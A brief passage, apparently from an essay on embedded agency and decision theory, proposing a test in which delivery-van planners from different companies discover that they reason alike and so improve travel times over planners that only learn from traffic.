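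A sceptic can reply that the fleet's designer could find the one-quarter rule using ordinary expected utility, since Russell and Subramanian already recommend judging a program by its overall results. A harder test would use vans from different companies, whose planners have to discover that they reason alike. If planners that look for such similarities reach 18.8 minutes, while equally powerful planners that only learn from traffic stay at 20, the embedded view will have improved an ordinary decision.
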